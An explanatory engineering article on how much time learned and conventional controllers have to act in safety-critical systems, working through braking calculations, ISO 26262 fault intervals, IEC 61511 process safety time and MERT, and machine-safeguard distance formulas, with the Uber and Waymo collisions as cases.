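# Safety margins and reaction-time budgets for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

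## Background: controllers, fallbacks and the time available to act

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads measurements from a running machine, works out a command and sends it to the machine's motors, valves or brakes. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that steers a car, moves a robot arm or holds the pressure in a chemical reactor. Engineers call the car, the robot arm and the reactor safety-critical systems because a wrong or late command in them can kill people.

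A controller turns measurements into commands. Traditionally an engineer writes the rule for doing this, but in a learned controller some or all of the rule comes from training on data. The term also covers a conventional braking program that acts on the output of a trained perception model, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images. For *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small learned controller, a network with 769 adjustable parameters trained in simulation to balance a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. They acknowledge that a textbook controller could do the same job, but a pendulum falls fast, which makes it a good test of timing. They assume that neural networks are untrustworthy. A network can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and an attacker can mislead it with tiny changes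 to its input. Its response time also varies widely, because the usual software and graphics processors are tuned for average speed rather than the worst case.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car closing on an obstacle or a vessel under rising pressure. Engineers state a limit for the hazard (no contact with the obstacle, no pressure above the design value), and the violation is the moment the system crosses that limit. A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without unreasonable risk. For a car, this is often standstill away from traffic. Some systems cannot easily reach a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the pendulum stays up only while something balances it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the main automotive safety standard, defines "emergency operation" as a temporary mode that keeps a vehicle safe when it cannot reach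 a safe state directly or in time.

### Monitors and fallbacks

In one widely used design, simpler parts supervise a learned controller. While the system runs, a monitor determines whether a fallback must take over to prevent a violation. The fallback can be a simpler controller, a manoeuvre or a person. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is older than the present interest in neural networks. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) covers both the Simplex design and a variant in which the safety component gradually alters the main controller's command, subject to the safety limits, instead of switching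 abruptly.

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed, which is usually well before anything looks wrong. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues estimated the set of positions and speeds from which their fallback could bring the pole back to balance. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that set. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the index drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. Round trips to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished just within the 4-millisecond period of the control loop.

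Even this monitor could in principle act too late, because a single bad command might carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. For a full guarantee, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That choice is reasonable for a pendulum on a bench but would need stronger justification in a car.

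Intervening early also risks false alarms, which are interventions or warnings when no violation would have followed. A miss is a violation with no alarm early enough to be useful. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the trade-off for a monitor that switches to a recovery controller: a very cautious monitor reduces efficiency, while one that fails to detect danger may work smoothly most of the time and then let the vehicle leave its safe envelope.

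A correct alarm can thus still count as a miss if it comes too late. The fallback's response can also be correct but too late, because the physical process continues while the computer works and the valve or brake begins to move. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of functional safety, IEC (2022), gives an example of a safety function with a time limit. To keep a pressure vessel from rupturing, a certain valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. If the valve takes 5 seconds to open fully, the vessel may already have burst.

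### The braking example

A learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead and, for whatever reason, does not slow down. The fallback is to brake, which slows the car by 6 m/s every second. The violation is hitting the obstacle.

The **time to violation** is the time until contact if the learned controller stays in control. At a constant 20 m/s, the car covers 60 m in 3 s.

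Three seconds is not, however, the time the monitor has. From 20 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² takes 20/6 = 3.33 s to stop the car. The speed falls evenly from 20 to 0, so the average over that time is 10 m/s, and the car covers 33.3 m. In symbols, with speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a), here 20²/(2×6) = 33.3 m. Braking must therefore begin while the car is still at least 33.3 m from the obstacle, which leaves 60 − 33.3 = 26.7 m to travel at full speed. The car covers those 26.7 m in 1.33 s. This is the **time left to act**, the time from now until the last moment at which the fallback can take effect and still prevent the violation. With d for the distance to the obstacle:

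time left to act = (d − v²/(2a)) / v = d/v − v/(2a) = 60/20 − 20/(2×6) = 3 − 1.67 = 1.33 s

A car that takes 3.33 s to stop can avoid a collision 3 s away, with time to spare, because its average speed while braking is half its original speed. The stop therefore uses only 1.67 s of the time to violation, half its own duration.

The **reaction time**, assumed here to be 0.6 s, runs from the call for intervention until the fallback takes effect. Subtracting it from the 1.33 s available before braking must begin leaves a **time reserve** of 0.73 s. The distances give the same result. If the monitor calls for the brakes immediately, the car travels 12 m during the reaction time and 33.3 m while braking, and stops 14.7 m short of the obstacle, a distance it would cover in 0.73 s at its original speed. The reserve shrinks by one second every second while the car holds its speed, so if the monitor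 waits more than 0.73 s, the car can't stop before the obstacle.

Impact speed rises quickly with any delay beyond that point. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, only 0.17 s over the limit, the car has 30 m left when it starts braking and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h. With 2 s, it hits at 12.6 m/s. In both cases the system takes the right action before the collision, but too late to prevent it.

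The figures assume that the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes, then immediately decelerates at a constant, full rate. They also assume that the monitor has the exact distance to the obstacle, the obstacle stays still, and the car cannot steer around it. On a real car, deceleration builds up gradually. A steady build-up over 0.4 s is equivalent to about 0.2 s of delay, which a designer can add to the reaction time. The table shows how much the result changes when one input changes and the reaction time stays at 0.6 s.

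| Case | Time to violation | Braking distance | Time left to act | Time reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 20 m/s, 60 m, 6 m/s² | 3.00 s | 33.3 m | 1.33 s | 0.73 s |
| Speed 25 m/s | 2.40 s | 52.1 m | 0.32 s | −0.28 s |
| Slippery road, deceleration 4 m/s² | 3.00 s | 50.0 m | 0.50 s | −0.10 s |
| Obstacle really 50 m away | 2.50 s | 33.3 m | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |

A negative reserve means that the car hits the obstacle. This happens on the slippery road even though the time to violation is 3 s, the same as in the base case, so a monitor that measured only the time to violation could not distinguish a comfortable stop from a crash. Higher speed reduces the reserve in two ways, because the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs more road to stop.

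Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, derive the same expression, d/v − v/(2a), for emergency braking before a stationary obstacle. They call it the **reaction-time budget**, the longest reaction time allowed, which a designer must divide among sensing, computation, communication and actuation. In the example, a car that must be able to stop for anything that appears 60 m ahead has a budget of 1.33 s. Sharma and colleagues count against it the delay before the vision model first recognises the obstacle, any network delay and the model's computing time. Their simulated car brakes only when several camera frames in a row show an obstacle. At 10 frames a second, each extra frame adds 0.1 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m. They also stress that the budget changes with the vehicle's speed and braking power, so a system that is fast enough in town may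 be too slow on a motorway.

### Two collisions

The same formula applies to real cases, though they are more complicated than the example. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, under the control of its automated driving system, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The system first detected her 5.6 s before impact. It then repeatedly changed its classification of her among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier track each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. At 3.9 s before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and moving at 20 m/s. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If the point of impact is treated as a fixed obstacle, the formula gives about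 2.3 s to act from that moment.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before impact, roughly 0.2 s after the time left to act at the capped deceleration had run out. The investigators found that the car could have braked harder, at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have left about 0.1 s to act. Both estimates are optimistic because they leave out the time the brakes need to build up force. The system then suppressed braking for 1 s, as Uber had programmed it to do in an emergency, while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The pause was longer than any time left to act, and the system did not alert the operator when it began.

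The operator was the fallback for the automated system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator could well have prevented the collision. Still, a design that detects a person 5.6 s before impact but recognises the emergency only at 1.2 s leaves the fallback very little time to respond to a warning.

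In a more recent collision, the car seems to have responded quickly but still not had enough room to stop. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). It also said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that the child's injuries were minor (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). If the car braked at the 6 m/s² of the example, it would have stopped in time with another 0.6 m of road, or with brakes that took effect 0.08 s sooner. The speeds are Waymo's own figures, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the crash. Passing parked vehicles more slowly would also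 give a car more time to act when somebody steps out.

### The main bodies of rules

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, and several standards govern it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Its second edition dates from 2010, and the CASS Scheme Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date for the third. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. ISO 13855 specifies how far a light curtain or similar safeguard must be from a dangerous machine part, given how fast a person approaches and how long the machine takes to stop. ISO 10218 sets safety requirements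 for industrial robots, including their stopping functions.

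## How functional-safety standards define the time available

In the braking example, the time limit came from speed, distance and braking power. Engineers who certify a car or a chemical plant must express such limits in the terms of a standard, and each term defines an interval with its own start and end. ISO 26262 and the process-industry standards both measure time from a failure. This has caused so much confusion in process plants that the committee behind IEC 61511 plans to move the starting point later.

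### The intervals in ISO 26262

In ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition, such as a broken sensor wire, that can make part of a vehicle's electronics fail. A hazardous event is a hazard, such as unwanted acceleration, in a situation where it can hurt someone, such as behind a queue of stopped cars. A safety goal is the top-level requirement that guards against such an event, for instance that the car must not accelerate unless the driver asks it to. Five time intervals connect faults, hazardous events and safety goals.

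| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) | the fault occurs | a hazardous event first becomes possible, if no safety mechanism acts |
| Fault detection time interval (FDTI) | the fault occurs | a safety mechanism detects it |
| Fault reaction time interval (FRTI) | the safety mechanism detects the fault | the vehicle reaches a safe state or emergency operation |
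| Fault handling time interval (FHTI) | the fault occurs | the vehicle reaches a safe state or emergency operation |
| Emergency operation tolerance time interval (EOTTI) | emergency operation begins | continuing in it would carry an unreasonable risk |

The FHTI is the sum of the detection and reaction intervals. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition that the design must meet:

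FDTI + FRTI = FHTI < FTTI

The FTTI depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, such as how much force the motor can apply and how close the next car is. A faster processor may well shorten the FHTI, but it doesn't lengthen the FTTI. Published work often confuses the two. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on processors for spacecraft, describes the FTTI as the time needed to detect a fault, respond and return to a safe state, and then lists a shorter FTTI as a benefit of rapid recovery. By the standard's definition, a shorter FTTI is a disadvantage because it leaves less time to detect and handle a fault. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, formally defines the FHTI as starting at detection, but then explains it as starting at the fault.

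Some of the confusion may come from a change in the wording of the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). It was among the 97 of 142 terms from the 2011 vocabulary that ISO changed in 2018, according to JSA's *ISO 26262 第 2 版 解説書*, a Japanese guide to the second edition. The older wording, which Texas Instruments (2023) still used in a safety manual for microcontrollers, defines the FTTI as how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. The 2018 definition makes it the *minimum* time from a fault to a *possible* hazardous event. A designer therefore can't use an average over ordinary driving, in which most faults would not harm anyone for a long time.

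Some vehicles cannot safely stop as soon as a fault occurs. Stoffel gives the example of a driverless truck on a motorway, which would endanger the traffic behind it if it stopped in its lane. It has to keep driving to the next exit, or at least to a safe stopping place. The truck must enter emergency operation within the FTTI and then reach a safe state before the EOTTI runs out. The EOTTI can be much longer than the FTTI because it depends largely on the chance of a second fault while the truck is without its usual backup. Stoffel lists a target of 100 failures per billion hours for hardware at the second of the four automotive safety levels. If the remaining computer fails at that rate, the chance of it failing during a ten-minute drive to the exit is about 1 in 60 million.

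Switching to a backup also takes time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) studies a car that must keep driving after a failure, in which the logic that selects the healthy channel must complete the whole switch within the FTTI. Stoffel tested a design in a heavy truck that avoids running a third channel permanently. Two computers run the driving software and compare results, and a third joins in only when they disagree, to identify which one is wrong. In the worst case, the system took 3.2 s to handle a fault, during which a truck at 25 m/s covers 80 m. The design therefore suits only hazards with an FTTI longer than 3.2 s.

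### Deriving an FTTI for a safety goal

ISO 26262 requires developers to identify the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how to do so. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019) points out this lack of guidance and presents a process for deriving time limits, and the requirements that follow from them, throughout development. *Fault Tolerance Time Interval* (Frese, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2020) also finds both the definition and the guidance in the standards unsatisfactory.

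The end of the interval is also open to interpretation. Denomme and colleagues end it when the vehicle violates a safety goal, whereas the 2018 definition ends it when a hazardous event could occur. A car can violate the goal "no unrequested acceleration" some tenths of a second before anyone is in danger, so the two readings can give different limits for the same fault.

The start of the fault tolerant time interval is easier to establish than the end, at least in a test, because engineers inject the fault themselves and record the time. Unwanted acceleration could count as a hazardous event as soon as it begins, when the gap to the next car falls below some value, or only at contact. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement to choose the point. Truck makers have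 the added difficulty that many companies develop and integrate a truck's electronics, and all of them need to agree on that point.

Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, propose a way to calculate the FTTI for trucks. Engineers choose a malfunction and a matching hazardous event from their hazard analysis, and design a vehicle test that simulates the hazard. They then set a risk threshold, which is the distance the vehicle may travel because of the malfunction before they consider the risk unreasonable. They use the equations of motion to calculate the FTTI from this threshold and the test data. Jones and colleagues apply the method to unintended acceleration, unintended motion, unintended direction and increased stopping distance.

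The calculation is short. Take a car moving at a steady speed in slow traffic, and suppose a fault in its electric drive adds an unwanted acceleration a of 2 m/s². The engineers decide that the car may gain at most 0.25 m on the vehicle ahead. With s for that distance and t for the time since the fault, s = ½at², so:

FTTI = √(2s/a) = √(2 × 0.25 / 2) = 0.5 s

After half a second, the car is also moving 1 m/s faster than it should. The threshold has to be small enough for the driver to correct that extra speed by braking. If the car has no driver, the designer must also decide whether the braking manoeuvre counts as part of the response.

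The 2024 method covers more varied traffic. It uses the Streetscope Collision Hazard Measure, a commercial score from 0 to 100 that combines distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and road conditions. For each combination of malfunction and driving situation, the engineers choose the score at which the hazardous event begins. They then use simulation and test-vehicle camera data to measure how long the vehicle takes to exceed that score after a fault. The shortest time found for a hazard becomes its FTTI.

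Somebody still has to choose the 0.25 m or the score, but suppliers can now argue over a number, and another team can repeat the measurement. As with any search for a minimum, the tests in the 2024 method may omit the worst situation, so the shortest interval they find may be longer than the true minimum. The catalogue of driving situations that Jones and colleagues provide reduces that risk but does not remove it.

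### Dividing 500 milliseconds among components

The half-second from the example must cover everything between the fault and the loss of drive torque. Suppose that every 40 ms a monitor compares the motor's torque with the torque the driver has requested. It declares a fault only after three mismatches in a row, so that one noisy reading does not cut the power in fast traffic. The times below are illustrative.

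| Step | Interval | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading reaches the monitor | detection | 20 ms |
| Three comparisons, 40 ms apart, confirm the fault | detection | 120 ms |
| Monitor finishes its calculation | detection | 10 ms |
| Shut-off command crosses the vehicle network | reaction | 30 ms |
| Power electronics switch off | reaction | 20 ms |
| Drive torque dies away | reaction | 150 ms |
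| **Fault handling time interval** | | **350 ms** |
| **Unused part of the 500 ms** | | **150 ms** |

The confirmation takes 120 ms because the fault may occur just after a comparison, in which case the monitor needs a full 40 ms to see the first bad value and another 80 ms to see two more. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to timing in safety standards from the chip maker Analog Devices, applies the same reasoning to any periodic self-test, where a fault can go unnoticed for a whole test interval. According to the guide, engineers add up guaranteed maximum times, even though the components are unlikely to all be at their slowest together. It cites IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety communication networks, which allows measurements only as a plausibility check on the worst-case calculation.

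At 350 ms the car has gained no more than 0.12 m, about half the permitted distance. The designer might use some of the spare 150 ms to reduce false alarms. Requiring five bad comparisons in a row instead of three would add 80 ms and still fit, but requiring seven would add 160 ms and bring the total to 510 ms, over the 500 ms limit.

A stricter risk threshold can use up the margin just as easily. If another company in the project accepts only 0.125 m, the FTTI falls to 354 ms and the spare time to 4 ms. An unwanted acceleration of 4 m/s² with the original threshold has the same effect. Because the FTTI varies with the square root of the distance, halving the threshold shortens it by only 29%, but that is nearly all the spare time in this design.

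Each row in the table can become a requirement for a different supplier. The more components a function passes through, the more delays the engineers have to fit into the total. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* describes how moving the work to one central computer reduces these delays but creates a single point of failure, which designers must cover with redundant hardware or software.

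### The next edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 definitions still apply. In August 2026, the British standards body BSI listed the vocabulary from ISO (2018) as current but under review. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the third edition no earlier than 2027. A July timetable from the consultancy Omnex, *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), gives the second quarter of 2028.

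Omnex expected the main draft ballot at the end of 2027, but ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 (supporting processes) on 14 October 2026, so at least one part is ahead of that timetable. Part 1, which contains the interval definitions, was at an earlier stage on 3 March, when ISO closed comments on its second working draft.

UL expected the new edition to cover artificial intelligence, among other topics. Omnex lists machine-learning validation and the timing of risk at run time among the gaps for the committees to address. However, the draft of Part 8 is still limited to malfunctions, so the FTTI has no starting point when a learned controller misjudges a scene without a fault.

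### Process safety time

A process plant usually has a control system that keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, and a separate safety system that acts when they leave their safe range. Each safety function links a sensor, a logic solver (the computer that makes the decision) and a final element, usually a valve. The function's time limit is the process safety time, a term with more than one definition.

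IEC 61511 defines the process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives a similar definition and adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even under worst-case conditions. In Part 4 of IEC 61508, as Analog Devices quotes it, the interval starts at the same point but ends at the deadline for completing the protective action.

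The IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 definitions can give very different process safety times. Suppose a vessel would burst 60 s after a failure, but its contents go on heating for 15 s after the feed valve has closed. The process safety time is 60 s under IEC 61511 and 45 s under IEC 61508. A note in IEC 61511 tells designers to allow for such lags, but the definition itself includes them in the interval. A designer who reads only the definition could conclude that the valve can safely finish closing at 55 s.

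Texas Instruments describes the FTTI as similar to process safety time, but the FTTI starts with a fault in the vehicle's electronics, whereas process safety time can start with a failure in the plant, such as a stopped pump, while the safety system is working correctly. Faults in the safety system itself need a separate check. With a single channel, Analog Devices explains, the self-test interval plus the time to react to a detected fault must be shorter than the process safety time. For functions that must act more than once a year, IEC 61508 alternatively allows a self-test that runs at least 100 times as often as the function has to act. With two channels, the test interval matters less because the healthy channel can still bring the plant to a safe state.

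Practical specifications often count the response time from when a measured value is reached instead of from the failure. The guidance to the first edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted as Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), gives the example of closing a valve within 5 s when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. The valve's supplier can use this figure. However, the same page describes the purpose of a safety function for that vessel as keeping the pressure from exceeding 100 bar. If both figures applied to one design, the valve would start to close only when the pressure had already reached the limit. The trip point, the value at which the safety function acts, has to be far enough below the limit to leave time for the response.

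### Why the clock starts too early for the equipment

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, uses a chemical reactor to show the problem with measuring process safety time from the failure. The reaction produces heat, and a pump circulates coolant to remove it. If the pump fails, the process safety time begins at once, but the safety function has nothing to respond to yet. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, and the reactor warms slowly through its normal operating range before its temperature reaches the trip point. The sensor detects this later still, because it sits in a thermowell, a protective metal sleeve that has to heat up first.

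Marszal gives no times for this sequence. The following are illustrative.

| Time after the pump fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pump stops; process safety time begins |
| 20 s | Coolant stops flowing |
| 360 s | Temperature leaves the normal range |
| 560 s | Reactor contents reach the trip temperature |
| 600 s | Sensor in the thermowell reaches the trip temperature |
| 630 s | Pressure exceeds what the vessel can withstand |

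The process safety time is 630 s, but the safety function can use only the last 30 s. If it has to close a 30-inch valve, the valve alone needs about 30 s, by Marszal's rule of thumb that a valve moves about an inch a second. The sensor and logic solver can add as much as 2 s. A response of 32 s is only 5% of the process safety time, yet the valve finishes closing 2 s after the vessel has passed its limit.

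The committee proposes replacing process safety time with the maximum equipment response time, or MERT. MERT runs from when the temperature at the sensor is high enough to trigger the safety function until the hazardous event, so it is 30 s in the example. Marszal says that machinery standards already use the idea. The phrase "process safety time" will stay in IEC 61511 because too many people use it, but the committee intends to replace it with MERT in the requirement on response times.

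The new starting point corrects the larger error, but the end point still needs care. Closing the feed valve does not cool a reactor that is already running away, and a chemical that stops the reaction takes time to mix. If mixing takes 10 s, the equipment has only 20 s to finish its work. The IEC 61508 definition explicitly accounts for this by ending the interval when the action must be complete. A sound specification would combine MERT's late start with IEC 61508's earlier end.

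Marszal described the change in January 2025 and expected the new edition in 2026. The IEC 61511 collection issued on 13 February (IEC, 2026) still contained the 2016 requirements, with a 2017 amendment. In September, a standards shop still listed the guidance from IEC (2016) as the latest edition. Those texts require reaching a safe state within the process safety time. A plant can already use MERT, because a safety function that prevents the event after a late start has also prevented it within the longer interval.

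In Marszal's view, a total response time for the whole function is not enough, because the valve supplier needs to know how fast the valve must be. Kenexis starts with a standard allowance of 10 s: 1 s for the sensor, 1 s for the logic solver and 8 s for the final element. The valve gets most of this time because sensors and logic solvers typically take only 0.1 to 0.3 s each. Engineers then check every function against its own limit and record the exceptions. A large valve may need 30 s, which is acceptable only if the process can tolerate the delay. A compressor that is running too fast may need a response within a second or two, or less.

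### Should a safety function respond within half the time?

According to Marszal, a safety function as a whole only has to respond faster than its MERT. Many process engineers follow a rule of thumb that it should respond in less than half the process safety time, but he says this is not required. He says some people justify the rule with a version of the Nyquist sampling theorem. That theorem concerns how often one must sample a signal to reconstruct it, so it doesn't justify requiring a valve to close in half the available time.

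A better argument for a margin is that equipment slows down with age. Deposits make valves stick, seals wear, and fouled thermowells transfer heat more slowly. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for the UK's Institute of Measurement and Control, treats the margin as an allowance for this slowing. Dearden counts the process safety time from the trip point, so the calculation already avoids the early start that concerns the IEC 61511 committee.

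Let T be the response time of a component when new, G the fraction by which it slows each year, and M the mission time, the years of service before the plant restores the component to as-new condition. Dearden gives two models:

linear growth: response time at the end = T × (1 + G × M)

compound growth: response time at the end = T × e^(G × M)

A function that uses half the available time when new can double its response time before it is too slow. The half rule therefore allows for ten years of slowing at 10% a year in the linear model (G = 1/10), or 6.9% a year in the compound model (G = ln 2 / 10). Dearden finds these rates disconcertingly high, and would question the design of any function that its engineers expected to slow so much. A function that uses 75% of the available time when new can still tolerate compound slowing of 2.9% a year for ten years, and one that uses 90% can tolerate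 1.1% a year.

Dearden replaces the fixed fraction with the sum of the response times of the sensor, logic solver and final element at the end of their mission times. This sum must be less than the process safety time minus any delay that an inaccurate trip setting could cause. If there are no better figures from plant experience, Dearden suggests assuming that response times grow by 0.5% a year for logic and electrical equipment and 2% a year for sensors and valves in clean service. For equipment prone to deposits, corrosion or swelling seals, the initial default is the annual growth implied by the half rule, which is 7% compound or 10% linear.

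Applying these rates to Kenexis's 10 s allowance shows where the half rule goes wrong. The rule requires more than 20 s of available time in every case. The table compounds growth at 2% for the sensor, 0.5% for the logic solver, and either 2% or 7% for the valve, and it leaves out trip-setting delay.

| Valve service | Mission time | Response at the end | Half rule (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 years | 12.0 s | much stricter than needed |
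| Clean | 20 years | 14.5 s | stricter than needed |
| Fouling | 10 years | 18.4 s | about right |
| Fouling | 20 years | 35.0 s | far too lax |

The rule could force a plant to buy a faster valve than it needs if the valve stays clean. A function whose valve fouls over twenty years in place would pass the same rule but end up far too slow. Dearden offers the growth rates as suggestions, not as predictions for any particular valve, and measurements from the plant should replace them. Under the compound model, a valve that closes in 8.0 s when new and 8.6 s a year later is slowing by ln(8.6/8.0), or 7.2% a year. Dearden proposes early tests after perhaps 3, 6 and 12 months, with longer intervals once the trend is clear. If a component exceeds its predicted end-of-life response time early, the plant must repair it and revise the design or the mission time.

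Marszal and Dearden disagree less than they first appear to. Marszal's condition must hold throughout a function's service life, so a new function needs some margin, though not necessarily half. Kenexis's allowances already include some margin. A six-inch valve that closes in about 6 s is 2 s inside its 8 s allowance, enough for ten years of slowing at 2.9% a year, which covers Dearden's figure for clean service. At the 7% default for fouling, the valve would exceed its allowance after about four years.

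## How reaction time sets the required distance

A limit in seconds suits a valve that has to close before a vessel bursts. When a person can walk up to a machine, or one car follows another, the time available depends on the distance between them, so many rules state the limit as a distance. The required distance has to cover how much the gap can shrink before the machine or following car stops, plus an allowance for measurement errors, so it increases with reaction time.

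### Placing a safeguard

Light curtains and laser scanners stop a machine when somebody enters the area they cover. The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning them, is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

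S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Separation distance between the safeguard and the danger | At least 100 mm |
| K | Speed at which a person or a hand approaches | 1600 mm/s for walking, 2000 mm/s for hands and arms |
| T | Overall response time, from detection until the machine has stopped | Measured or calculated |
| D_DS | Reaching distance: how far a hand or arm can get over, through or under the detection zone | Depends on the safeguard |
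| Z | Supplement for measurement errors, reflections, weakening brakes and similar effects | Depends on the application |

If an approach speed of 2000 mm/s gives a required distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1600 mm/s, but the distance must still be at least 500 mm.

T includes both the reaction time and the stopping time. For a new machine, the designer can calculate it by adding the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. The alternative is to measure it ten times and use the highest value. Even if nothing about the machine changes, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten, though the difference may be slight.

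DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example with a camera system or 3D laser scanner mounted above an industrial robot. If a person approaches at K = 1600 mm/s and the robot takes T = 0.3 s to stop, the person walks 480 mm in that time. The rest of the required distance depends largely on the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect.

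| Smallest object detected | K × T | Reaching distance | Position error | Allowance for object size | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 50 mm | 55 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 70 mm | 1450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 200 mm | 1580 mm |

A sensor that can detect objects as small as 55 mm will typically detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get past it undetected. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 mm, it can miss a whole outstretched arm. That 15 mm difference adds 477 mm to the required distance, which is as far as a person walks in 0.3 s, the system's entire response time.

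The formula can also be solved for the longest permissible response time, (S − D_DS − Z)/K. If the factory has only 1.2 m of floor between the edge of the detection zone and the robot's reach, the 55 mm sensor allows (1200 − 388 − 105)/1600 = 0.44 s. The 70 mm sensor allows 0.14 s, which may be too short for a large robot to stop. Using the 55 mm sensor instead of the 70 mm one therefore adds 0.30 s to the time budget, which can be more than a faster computer would save.

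The distance protects only people who approach as the formula assumes. BSI notes that the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.3 s, which is more than the 973 mm distance.

### Robots that slow down as people approach

A fixed distance is suited to a danger that stays in one place. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a term for machinery that moves towards the person, and a similar rule applies to robots that share a workspace with people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that the gap never falls below a protective separation distance that depends on both their speeds.

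The rule used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot applications (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) places the rule in clause 5.14.5 and the distance formulas in Annex L. The annex is normative, so the formulas are binding.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) calculates the six-term distance for a UR5, a small industrial arm, placing blocks on a table alongside people. It assumes that a hand moves at up to 0.8 m/s and the robot at up to 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s.

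| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 m |
| Robot motion during the reaction time | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 m |
| Intrusion distance: how far a hand can get before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.08 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | assumed | 0.02 m |
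| Uncertainty in the robot's position | assumed | 0.02 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | | **0.35 m** |

More than half of the required distance comes from the person's movement. The person keeps moving until the robot stops, so stopping time adds to the required distance even though the robot travels only a short way while stopping.

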